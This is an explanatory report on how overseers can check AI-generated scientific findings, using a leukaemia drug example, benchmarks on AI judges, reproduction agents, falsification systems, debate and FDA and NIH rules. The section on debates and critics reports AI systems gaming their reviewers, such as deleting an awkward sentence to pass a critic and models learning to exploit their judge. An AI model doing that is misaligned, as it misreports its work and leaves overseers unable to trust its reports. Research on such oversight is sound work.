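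Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on tens of thousands of past results, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. Its best version reached an AUROC of 82% and a Brier score of 0.18. A 2026 study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reports a similar result in language-processing research, where small models trained on real outcomes did at least as well as leading general ones. Training on real outcomes seems to help more than general ability does.

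Three things limit what an overseer can conclude from the biological test. The first is leakage: the researchers removed the result in question from the evidence they showed the models, but the datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. If so, the 74–82% is too high for new hypotheses.

Ranking skill also did not carry over between kinds of hypothesis. When the researchers trained a model on two kinds and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed at a sensible level, but it largely lost its ability to rank. A model that ranks gene experiments well may therefore rank leukaemia drugs poorly.

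Finally, half of the hypotheses in the test were true, which is unlikely on a real list. A well-calibrated prediction of 80% on the test means odds of 4 to 1 that the hypothesis is true. If only a tenth of the hypotheses on a list are true, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%, so an overseer who relied on the 80% would be far too confident.

### What thousands of scientists thought of AI hypotheses

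The largest study of AI-proposed hypotheses measured expert opinion and included no experiments. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 121,640 preprints, most of them in biology and medicine. An AI model extracted the scientific puzzle behind each paper and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers then gave 26 language models the puzzle and some background, without the authors' hypotheses, and asked for new ones.

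The researchers sent each author five of the hypotheses proposed for that author's paper. The authors rated each hypothesis on how novel and feasible it was, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they were to pursue it. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

Only 0.8% of the papers proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that something has no effect, and every AI model did so even less often. In 91% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did. The gap remained when the models received more of the paper or could search the web. One likely reason is that journals prefer positive results, so null hypotheses are rare in the models' training data. Some authors may also have known from early experiments that there was no effect, information no model could have had.

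If nobody proposes the null hypothesis, an overseer may waste money on unnecessary experiments. In an earlier example, an AI system proposed 60 drugs because of a false claim that leukaemia cells need a certain protein. The most useful hypothesis would have been that the cells survive without it. One experiment could have confirmed that and made testing the 60 drugs unnecessary, but reviewers can't rank a hypothesis that nobody has proposed.

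The scientists' preferences matter too, because scientists often decide what gets tested. How probable they thought a hypothesis was affected their willingness to pursue it more than twice as strongly as how novel or feasible it seemed. If their judgment is sound, this should raise the base rate of true hypotheses among those tested. They also preferred hypotheses similar to their own, and rated these similar hypotheses as more probable but less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they didn't rate them any lower. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so some of this reluctance may have been a reaction to the source.

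### AI models as judges

Bao and colleagues also asked three AI models to rate hypotheses, giving them the same instructions as the scientists. The AI and expert ratings agreed only weakly on every quality, with correlations no higher than 0.35. The correlation was highest for the probability of being true, which matters most to an overseer.

The main problem was that the models gave almost everything a fairly good score, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use the whole nine-point scale made little difference. If most of 1,000 drugs score between 6 and 7, small and mostly meaningless differences determine which ones reach the top 100.

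The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.3 and the authors' 6.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.7 and 4.4. The expert ratings did not support this preference. If such a judge ranked human and AI proposals together, it could place the human ones lower for no good reason.

Asking a model to choose directly between two hypotheses worked a little better, and the models agreed with the experts 53–61% of the time. But they sometimes changed their choice when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. Bao and colleagues didn't test Co-Scientist, whose simulated debates are more elaborate than a single question, but their results are a reason to ask how stable its rankings are.

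The three AI judges are fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Training on expert ratings helped. The researchers trained a small open model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The biology version picked the one the scientist had rated more probable 67% of the time, compared with 55% for one of the untrained judges, which could search the web. Conference reviewers agreed with each other about which of two papers was better 61% of the time, but they were judging finished papers, so the comparison is rough.

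None of these figures measure how often the experts or the models were right, because nobody tested the hypotheses. A model that agrees with experts also repeats their mistakes. Suppose the experts can pick the true hypothesis from a pair 75% of the time, and the model agrees with them 67% of the time, equally often whether they are right or wrong. The model then agrees with a correct expert in 50% of all pairs and disagrees with a mistaken one in another 8%, so its accuracy is about 58%, close to the 60% row in the table. To do better than the experts, a model would need to learn from experimental results.

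### A test of research judgment in AI safety

Experts don't always agree with each other either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers initially agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% among the ratings they then felt strongly about.

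The final test used 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and the estimated human agreement on these was 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Most other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

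The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to each other. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion.

These proposals were about AI safety, so the percentages don't apply to leukaemia drugs. This test also measured whether reviewers agreed, not whether they were right. But the method would be easy to use here. Two haematologists could score the proposed drugs separately, discuss the ones they disagree about, and then score them again. If their first scores barely agree, the overseer shouldn't rely on either ranking alone.

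AI models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of AI experiments while another program ran them and returned the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. It could try an idea, see the result and change course, so it didn't have to know in advance which idea would work.

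Biology offers far fewer chances to do this, since each result may take weeks, but the approach can still reduce the number of experiments needed. Igoe and colleagues used their trained model to calculate which experiment was likely to reduce its uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way provided about 2.5 times as much information as the one the best general model chose when asked directly. When the trained model was also asked directly, without the calculation, it did no better than the general models. This was a simulation using experiments whose results were already in the datasets, and nobody has shown the same benefit in a working laboratory.

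### When to use a ranking

Ranking hypotheses is most useful when there are far more of them than a laboratory can test, when missing some good ones is acceptable, and when an experiment will follow. A search for new leukaemia drugs meets these conditions, but a search for dangerous side effects doesn't, because one harmful effect near the bottom of the list could matter more than everything at the top. When looking for side effects, an overseer should use a ranking to decide what to test first, without excluding anything because it ranks low.

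The reviewer should also have a track record of predicting experimental results for the same kind of hypothesis. A good record of predicting expert opinion is weaker evidence, and a fluent explanation of why a drug should work is weaker still.

A ranking can't replace the test because it provides much less evidence. In the worked example, being ranked in the top tenth roughly quadruples the odds that a drug works, from 1:9 to about 1:2. A positive result from an experiment with 80% power raises them sixteenfold. If the laboratory skipped the experiments and accepted the top 100 drugs, 68 of them would not work. Asking a second AI model to rank the same list may add very little if it learned from the same papers.

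An overseer should also avoid counting the ranking twice. The 88% in the table already includes the reviewer's judgment, because that judgment raised the base rate to 32%. If the same reviewer then calls the positive result convincing because the drug always looked promising, that opinion adds no new evidence.

A laboratory that tests only the top-ranked drugs can't learn how many of the lower-ranked ones would have tested positive. It could use ten of every 100 tests on drugs picked at random from the rest of the list. If the reviewer is as good as in the example, after ten similar rounds about 29% of the top-ranked drugs will have tested positive, compared with about 11% of the random ones. If the two rates are about the same, the ranking is no better than picking drugs at random.

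## Which checks can AI do, and which need a laboratory?

AI systems can now do much of the checking that relies on existing papers, databases and code. One agent reproduced 77% of the individual claims in 20 published cancer papers, and with a suitable tool the best agents answer about 98% or more of virus-database queries correctly. AI systems are worse at spotting mistakes than at repeating calculations, and two AI checkers tend to miss the same mistakes. A laboratory has to grow new cultures to find out whether the drug or the alcohol killed the leukaemia cells, because no existing record shows which one did.

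### Splitting a finding into parts

One method of scalable oversight is to split a hard question into easier ones and check each separately. The leukaemia report could be split like this:

| Part of the report | What settles it | How well AI does this kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| The cited papers and data exist and match the report | The papers and database records | 17–91% of virus-database queries correct unaided, 90–99.7% with a dedicated tool |
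| The p-value really is 0.03 | Re-running the analysis on the original counts | 77% of claims in 20 cancer papers reproduced |
| Other datasets also suggest that leukaemia cells need the protein the drug blocks | Existing measurements from other laboratories | 58–64% of true hypotheses accepted, and 8–10% of false ones |
| The drug, and not the alcohol, killed the cells | New cultures | AI can design the experiment, but someone or something has to run it |

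Splitting a finding into smaller claims makes errors easier to locate, but a single failed claim can make the whole finding fail. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues divided 901 findings into 2,190 small claims, counting the average, median and range of patients' ages, for instance, as three claims. Their agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, but every claim in only 64% of the findings.

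A list of parts also covers only what the report mentions. If the report doesn't say that the laboratory dissolved the drug in alcohol, an AI system could confirm every sentence without considering the alcohol's effects. The overseer therefore also needs someone who knows the experiment to list what could have gone wrong.

### Fetching the right data

AI agents have often failed at retrieval, which looks like the easiest check. Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, tested six agents with VirBench, a set of 120 queries about NCBI Virus, a public collection of virus sequences. A typical query is for the number of Lassa virus sequences from Africa that date from 2020 to 2025. The researchers found the correct numbers by hand on the database's website. Each agent tried every query three times, and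 only an exact match counted as correct.

The agents then repeated the test with gget virus, an ordinary program that applies the filters the same way every time.

| Agent | Correct unaided | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

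Unaided agents often stopped partway through a long download or applied a filter wrongly, and their accuracy fell sharply when a query had more than three or four filters. Some records also lack information in the expected field. For example, three influenza sequences from Korea had an empty location field, and the country appeared only in the virus's name.

A wrong dataset can lead to a believable conclusion. Luebbert, one of the study's authors, describes a query about the 2014 Ebola outbreak that should have returned 266 sequences. Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, then 15, then 5. Scientists use such sequences to estimate when an outbreak began, and the full set pointed to January 2014. One of the incomplete sets pointed to 1922, which any virologist would question. The set of 106 lacked the sequences from Guinea but pointed to April 2014, which looks reasonable.

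Asking the same question three times would have exposed that problem, because the three answers disagreed. GPT-5.5 was wrong about 9% of the time, but repeating the question would rarely have exposed its errors because it gave nearly identical answers each time.

The scores with the tool are probably slightly too high. The same team built the tool and the test, and both follow the behaviour of one website, so a record missing from the website would also be missing from the "correct" answer. Most of the remaining errors came from agents misusing the tool. GPT-5.2-pro did not use it in 25 of its 360 runs, despite being instructed to, which an overseer could see in the log. Newer models may not need the tool, but a fixed program is still cheaper to run and easier to inspect.

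### Repeating the analysis

Liu and colleagues gave their agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 papers based on SEER, a large American cancer registry, along with the data and their documentation. The agent wrote its own code. A number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published one.

Of the 420 claims that the agent failed to reproduce, 60% involved missing or revised data and 11% involved methods that the paper described too vaguely. The agent's mistakes explained another 11% of these failures, or about 2% of all the claims. A failed reproduction is therefore a reason to look for missing or revised data before accusing anyone of an error.

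The 77.4% may be somewhat too high, because the agent could see the published results while it worked. If a method was described vaguely, the agent could have tried several interpretations until one matched the published number. A separate AI check of the method reduces this risk, but hiding the results would be a stricter test.

Agents do much worse when they have to rebuild more of the research. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 93 tasks from 12 research areas, many of which involved running scientific simulations. The best agent earned 59% partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. Agents often built plausible models but were weakest at validating them.

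Inconsistent answers between runs can be a sign that an AI's analysis is wrong. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) used questions about real datasets, such as which gene scientists had disabled in a set of cells, with answers known from experiments or reliable records. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% on 76 questions that at least one human expert had solved, and 23.5% on 23 questions that none had. Of the questions it solved at least once in five attempts, it solved 86% of the easier ones and 44% of the harder ones at least four times. An overseer can run an unfamiliar analysis five times and distrust it if the answers differ. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can repeat the same error, as GPT-5.5 did.

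### Looking for mistakes

Finding an error in someone else's work is harder than repeating a calculation, because the checker doesn't know where to look. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published papers on AI. People confirmed 83% of the mistakes it reported, but it found only 60% of 90 errors that researchers had planted. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 planted errors, each serious enough to invalidate a paper's main claim. GPT-5 identified 39% of them, even with ten guesses per paper. Newer models may do better, and neither test covered laboratory biology.

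At those rates, a clean review is only mildly reassuring. If 20% of reports contain a serious mistake, and a checker finds 60% of those mistakes and raises no false alarms, about 9% of the reports it passes will still contain a serious mistake.

False alarms are a problem too. Liu and colleagues also had AI analysts search for reasonable alternative analyses that would change a paper's conclusions. The analysts flagged 55 of the 579 fully reproduced findings. A medical expert on the team examined ten flagged cases, dismissed nine and left one open. In one dismissed case, an AI analyst had redefined bone cancer in a way that added 3,974 records, which changed the result from no progress in survival to a significant improvement. The expert judged the original definition more suitable.

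Liu and colleagues reasonably see this as an encouraging sign for the medical papers, but the expert examined only flagged cases, so nobody knows how many real problems the AI analysts missed.

Even an imperfect check is worth running when it costs little. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), coding agents tried to rebuild biological AI tools at an average cost of $21 per attempt. Each completed experiment in the cancer replication project cost about $53,000. The tasks are very different, but an overseer could afford to have an agent re-run every analysis before paying for a single replication.

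### Telling an agent to refute the hypothesis

An overseer can ask an agent to prove a claim wrong instead of asking whether it looks right. In April 2026, Fa and Culjak argued for doing this routinely. They contrast biology with software, where a faulty program crashes or fails its tests, so each attempt rules something out. An agent that keeps re-analysing one biological dataset gets no such correction, and each new choice of patients or statistical model may only add another explanation that fits the data.

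Scientists have always known they should try to refute their own claims, but doing so took time they could spend writing the next paper. Agents can now make these attempts with little more effort than the original analysis took. Fa and Culjak would therefore consider a result incomplete without the best available attempt to refute it. They also want journals to ask for runnable code, so that reviewers can have their own agents try to refute the main claim. Even if the claim survives, they would call it a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it.

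Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that automates part of this. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientific claims must be open to refutation, and it works as follows:

1. A design agent proposes a test of something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true. It sees the names of the columns in each dataset but not the data, so it can't choose a test because the result looks good.
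2. Another AI check estimates whether the test is relevant to the hypothesis, and discards it if not.
3. A second agent writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, a score that averages no more than 1 if the hypothesis is false. In the example below, the e-value is 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value.
5. The system multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, and otherwise designs another test, up to a limit of three or five.

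The threshold of 10 limits the false-positive rate to 10%. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching £10, however they decide when to stop. In the same way, POPPER can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough without raising its false-positive rate.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a signalling molecule in the immune system.

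| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that change ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants in ZAP70 are linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The published total implies that POPPER treated the test without a result as if its p-value were 1. The product passed 10 after the fourth test, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

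To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationships. POPPER wrongly accepted 10.3% of hypotheses from a mixture of fields, and 8.2% and 8.5% of those in two sets about immune genes. It accepted 58–64% of the true hypotheses. Nine computational biologists were about as accurate on one of the gene sets but took almost ten times as long.

If 10% of an AI system's hypotheses are true, these rates mean that a hypothesis that passes POPPER has about a 44% chance of being true. That is too low to act on, but it makes the hypothesis much more worth testing in a laboratory than one with a 10% chance.

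The low error rate depends heavily on the AI models. Without the relevance check, the false positive rate rose to 34% and 30% in the two gene sets. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, it reached 78% in one set. The arithmetic is sound, but a test that has little to do with the hypothesis can still mislead an overseer.

Shuffled data also lack a common source of error found in real data. Two genes may be active in the same tissues because both work in white blood cells, without either regulating the other. Fa and Culjak mention a case in which POPPER wrongly accepted a gene's role because of an association in one type of white blood cell. POPPER has so far used only existing databases, so it couldn't switch the gene off and see what happened.

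An agent told to refute a claim can also succeed too easily by choosing a less precise analysis, as one did in the earlier vitamin D example. POPPER avoids this problem because it never declares a hypothesis false, only unproven. When an agent claims a refutation, the overseer should ask how large an effect its test could have detected.

### Debates, critics and persuasive reports

An overseer who reads one AI system's report sees only one side of the argument. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and compare it with debate between two models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse with a single adviser than with a debate when the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

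In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. This gain is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups that used weighted voting did better, at 65.3%. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

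AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Discussion among similar judges sometimes favoured the wrong answer. Judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

A debate between two AI models about the leukaemia drug would be useful if it revealed that the untreated cultures had received plain water, because the judge would then know which experiment to ask for. But no amount of debate could show what the alcohol had done to the cells.

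A separate critic model is simpler than a debate and is already part of commercial products. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a reviewer agent that flags incorrect citations, numbers with no traceable source, and figures that don't match their code. The announcement gives no error rates for the agent.

The system also corrects the problems that its reviewer flags, which makes the reviewer's final approval harder to interpret. Suppose a critic objects that the untreated cultures contained no alcohol. The writing agent can request new cultures or delete the sentence that mentions alcohol. Either change may satisfy the critic, but deleting the sentence takes far less work. Training can create the same incentive if it rewards a model for reports that a judge approves of. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which models trained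 through debate learned to exploit their judge, and another in which debate training made models less likely to game their rewards.

This problem may grow. Research cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Debate did best in a comparison of four oversight games, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. An overseer can at least keep the critic's original objections and give the finished report to a new critic that the writing agent has never had to satisfy.

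### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose 100 reports each contain a serious mistake, and each of two AI checkers misses 20% of such mistakes. If their errors are independent, the second checker finds 16 of the 20 mistakes that the first missed, leaving 4 undetected. If they miss the same mistakes, the second checker finds none of the 20.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for cases in between. When both checkers miss 20%, it simplifies to:

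share missed by both = 4% + 16% × correlation between their errors

| Correlation | Mistakes missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.36 | 10% |
| 1 (same blind spots) | 20% |

When 15 open models judged whether statements were true, the average correlation between their errors was 0.25. At that level, a second checker still catches more than half of the mistakes the first one misses, but twice as many get through as an overseer would expect if they assumed the errors were independent.

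Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also tried to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A pair of reviews that included a different model found 56.7% of planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews of the same kind, though that pair was among the best of several possible combinations.

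More capable models may also make more similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. Adding more judges doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

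Giving the checkers different information is probably more useful than giving them different names. One could read the report while the other received only the raw counts and the laboratory's notes. An overseer can also ask the same model about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. If the model accepts both "the drug kills more cells than alcohol alone" and "the drug kills no more cells than alcohol alone", it must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use this method to find shared errors without knowing the right answers, but it can't detect the error when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

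### Why biology has no proof checker

In mathematics, an overseer can avoid most of these problems. As Ding and colleagues explain, proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check proofs mechanically. Each step must follow from the previous ones by fixed rules, so a persuasive but faulty proof fails. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

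People checking a proof don't need to know how many attempts came before it. If an AI system writes 10,000 faulty proofs and then a valid one, the theorem is just as certain as if the first attempt had succeeded. But if it tests 10,000 useless drugs and reports one with a p-value of 0.03, that result is no evidence that the drug works.

A computer can confirm that the leukaemia analysis is correct, but more computing power can't separate the drug's effect from the alcohol's, because either effect would produce the same twelve counts. Six new cultures with alcohol alone could begin to separate the two in three days.

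Sometimes the new data already exist in another laboratory's files, so consistency checks, such as the audit of Kosmos's claims described earlier, are worth doing before an experiment. But these checks only help when someone's experiment happened to address the question.

### Could automated laboratories make experiments cheap?

If robots made experiments as cheap as running code, the gap between biology and mathematics would matter much less. Fa and Culjak expect agents with access to automated laboratories to close it eventually.

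*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a paper by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes the best-known recent attempt to have AI direct laboratory experiments. The companies connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins in a mixture of cell components, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients, received the results and planned the next batch. It lowered the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best previous method, and raised the yield by 27%.

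The project tested over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, according to *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40% in Autonomous Lab Collaboration*, and took six months, according to SynBioBeta, a trade publication. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* says that an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. But the project completed only about one round a month. Although the robots tested about 6,000 mixtures per round, GPT-5 had only five chances to use the results to change what they tested next.

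Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, argues that the savings could be much larger. *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an interview summary by the investor Sequoia Capital, puts people, space and equipment at 95% of the cost of ordinary laboratory research. It says that in an automated laboratory, 90% of the cost would be chemicals, and each dollar would buy ten times as much data. These are a company's claims about its own business, and the 40% saving was in the cost of making protein, not of doing experiments.

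Cheaper experiments would help with low statistical power. Detecting a 6% drop in living cells takes 600 or more cultures, which is impractical for a technician with a pipette. GPT-5 tested ten times that many samples in each round, although these were protein mixtures, which need less time and care than living cells. Robots also need complete instructions, so a second laboratory with the same equipment wouldn't have to guess at missing details like those that delayed the cancer replications.

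Robots can repeat a mistake, such as leaving the alcohol out of the untreated cultures, as efficiently as a correct step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard, so an agent that controls a laboratory has to be more reliable than one that only writes text. The title of an article by Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that people still have to keep the machines working.

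Automation will probably help most with experiments that fit on a small plate and give a clear measurement within days, such as tests of protein binding or cell survival. It can do much less to shorten the time a tumour takes to grow in a mouse, and nothing to shorten the years needed to learn whether a treatment helps patients with leukaemia live longer.

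## How much verification should a finding have before it is acted on?

An overseer should act on a finding when it is likely enough to be true, given the harm a mistake would do and the benefit a success would bring. In the leukaemia example, a 24% chance justifies growing more cells, but a trial in patients needs about 80%. To reach 80%, independent laboratories would have to replicate the finding in cells and then in mice. Existing US rules require little of this for AI-proposed hypotheses, and the most detailed framework for judging AI results about drugs is a draft that doesn't cover drug discovery.

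### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a finding is true, B the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and H the harm of acting on it if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger than the loss when:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

Djulbegovic and Hozo (2007) derived this threshold in *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?*, a response to Ioannidis's argument that most findings are false. The threshold implies that an overseer can sensibly act on a finding that is probably false, as long as the harm from a mistake would be much smaller than the benefit from a success.

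The table applies the rule to the leukaemia research, with invented costs. The gains are what remains after paying for the work.

| Decision | Loss if the claim is false | Gain if it is true | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the drug on twelve cultures | $1,000 | $19,000 | 5% |
| Repeat the test with better controls | $5,000 | $20,000 | 20% |
| Test the drug in mice | $50,000 | $150,000 | 25% |
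| Test 60 drugs that all depend on one claim | $60,000 | $20,000 | 75% |
| Start a trial in patients | $5 million | $1.25 million | 80% |

The trial has a high threshold because it can fail even if the preclinical finding is true. Suppose an approved treatment would be worth $50 million, and one in eight drugs with sound preclinical results is approved. A true finding is then worth $6.25 million on average, or $1.25 million after subtracting the trial's $5 million cost. If the finding is false, the whole $5 million is lost. That cost should include a value for the side effects patients suffer.

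The 80% threshold depends heavily on these figures. If the treatment were worth $100 million, the threshold would be 40%. If it were worth less than $40 million, the trial would not be worth running even with perfect preclinical evidence. A deadly disease with no good treatment therefore justifies a trial on weaker evidence than a mild disease does.

Benefits and harms can also be measured in lives. Djulbegovic and Hozo give the example of an oesophageal cancer trial that compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy plus chemotherapy. The researchers planned to enrol 150 patients but stopped at 121, because 88% of the patients on radiotherapy alone had died, against 59% of those on both treatments. The combined treatment itself had killed 2%. That gives a net benefit of 27 lives per 100 patients and a harm of 2, so the threshold was 2 ÷ (2 + 27), or 7%. The combined treatment had a 95% probability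 of being better.

In a more pessimistic scenario, where the combined treatment kills 12% of patients, the threshold rises to 41% and the probability that the combination is better falls to 80%. The margins of error on both figures are wide and overlap, so the researchers may have stopped too early.

Some overseers will also want to limit how much they could lose by being wrong. Djulbegovic and Hozo add a condition that caps the expected loss at a chosen share of the benefit. In the pessimistic version, an overseer willing to lose 30% of the benefit needs a probability of 58%. If the limit is 10%, the required probability rises to 86%, so the 80% would not be enough. They also warn that researchers often have poor data on harms, which makes any such threshold less certain than it looks.

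### What existing rules cover

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question that the AI model will help to answer.
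2. Define the model's role, and say what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A mistake could lead to a wrong dose, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means, so the risk is medium.

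The same reasoning applies to the leukaemia drug. An experiment by a second laboratory would make the decision depend less on the AI system's analysis, but a wrong decision would be just as serious.

However, the draft does not cover AI in drug discovery, so it does not apply to the proposal that a blood-pressure drug might treat leukaemia. It would probably apply later, if a company used an AI analysis of safety data to support a trial. Even then it would only be advice, because FDA guidance is not legally binding.

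The guidance is also still a draft. The FDA drug centre's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as one, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers 12 January to 20 October 2026, lists no final version. In January 2026 the agency and its European counterpart published ten principles that companies "can consider" when using AI in drug development. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA also plans guidance on checking AI software used in manufacturing and clinical research.

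It is hard to predict when any of this will become final. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) describes uncertainty after the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer left, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. In November 2026 the FDA (2026) again called a regulatory framework a key priority. It now uses the term "super intelligence", which an executive order tells federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

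Funders' rules apply earlier in the research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main US government funder of biomedical research. In an April 2026 reminder, NIH (2026) told applicants to address four things, which reviewers then assess:

- the strengths and weaknesses of the earlier research, such as small samples or missing controls
- a rigorous design, with random assignment and blinding where appropriate
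- biological factors such as sex and age
- proof that materials, such as cell lines and antibodies, are what the label says

Anyone applying to test the leukaemia drug in mice would therefore have to admit that the first experiment had only six cultures per group and that the untreated cultures received water instead of alcohol. The four points apply whether a person or an AI system had the idea.

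Many journals ask authors to follow the ARRIVE guidelines when reporting animal studies. The guidelines list ten essential items to report, including sample size, random assignment and blinding. They cover only reporting, so an unblinded study can comply if the paper reports the lack of blinding. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to disclose how they used AI and does not accept a chatbot as an author. Neither set of rules requires authors to disclose how many hypotheses an AI system proposed before the one in the paper.

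Funding for replication may increase. NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026) proposes to spend $161.71 million over five years, including $74.4 million for four replication centres. The centres would define success before each experiment, which would prevent later arguments over the criterion. They would spend the first year planning and start experiments in the second. NIH uses "reproducibility" to mean testing a hypothesis by several different methods, which may not be the meaning readers expect.

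An earlier, much smaller NIH scheme offered $50,000 per study, apparently only to scientists who wanted their own work repeated, according to the Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH*. These volunteers are probably more confident in their results than most scientists, so a high success rate would be weak evidence that research in general replicates.

### A standard for each use

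The table lists five ways to use an AI-generated finding and the checks an overseer could ask for before each one. An asterisk marks a check that NIH's expectations or the ARRIVE guidelines already cover at least partly. The unmarked checks are proposals.

| Check | Choosing an experiment | Publishing | Starting animal work | Starting a trial | Feeding other AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
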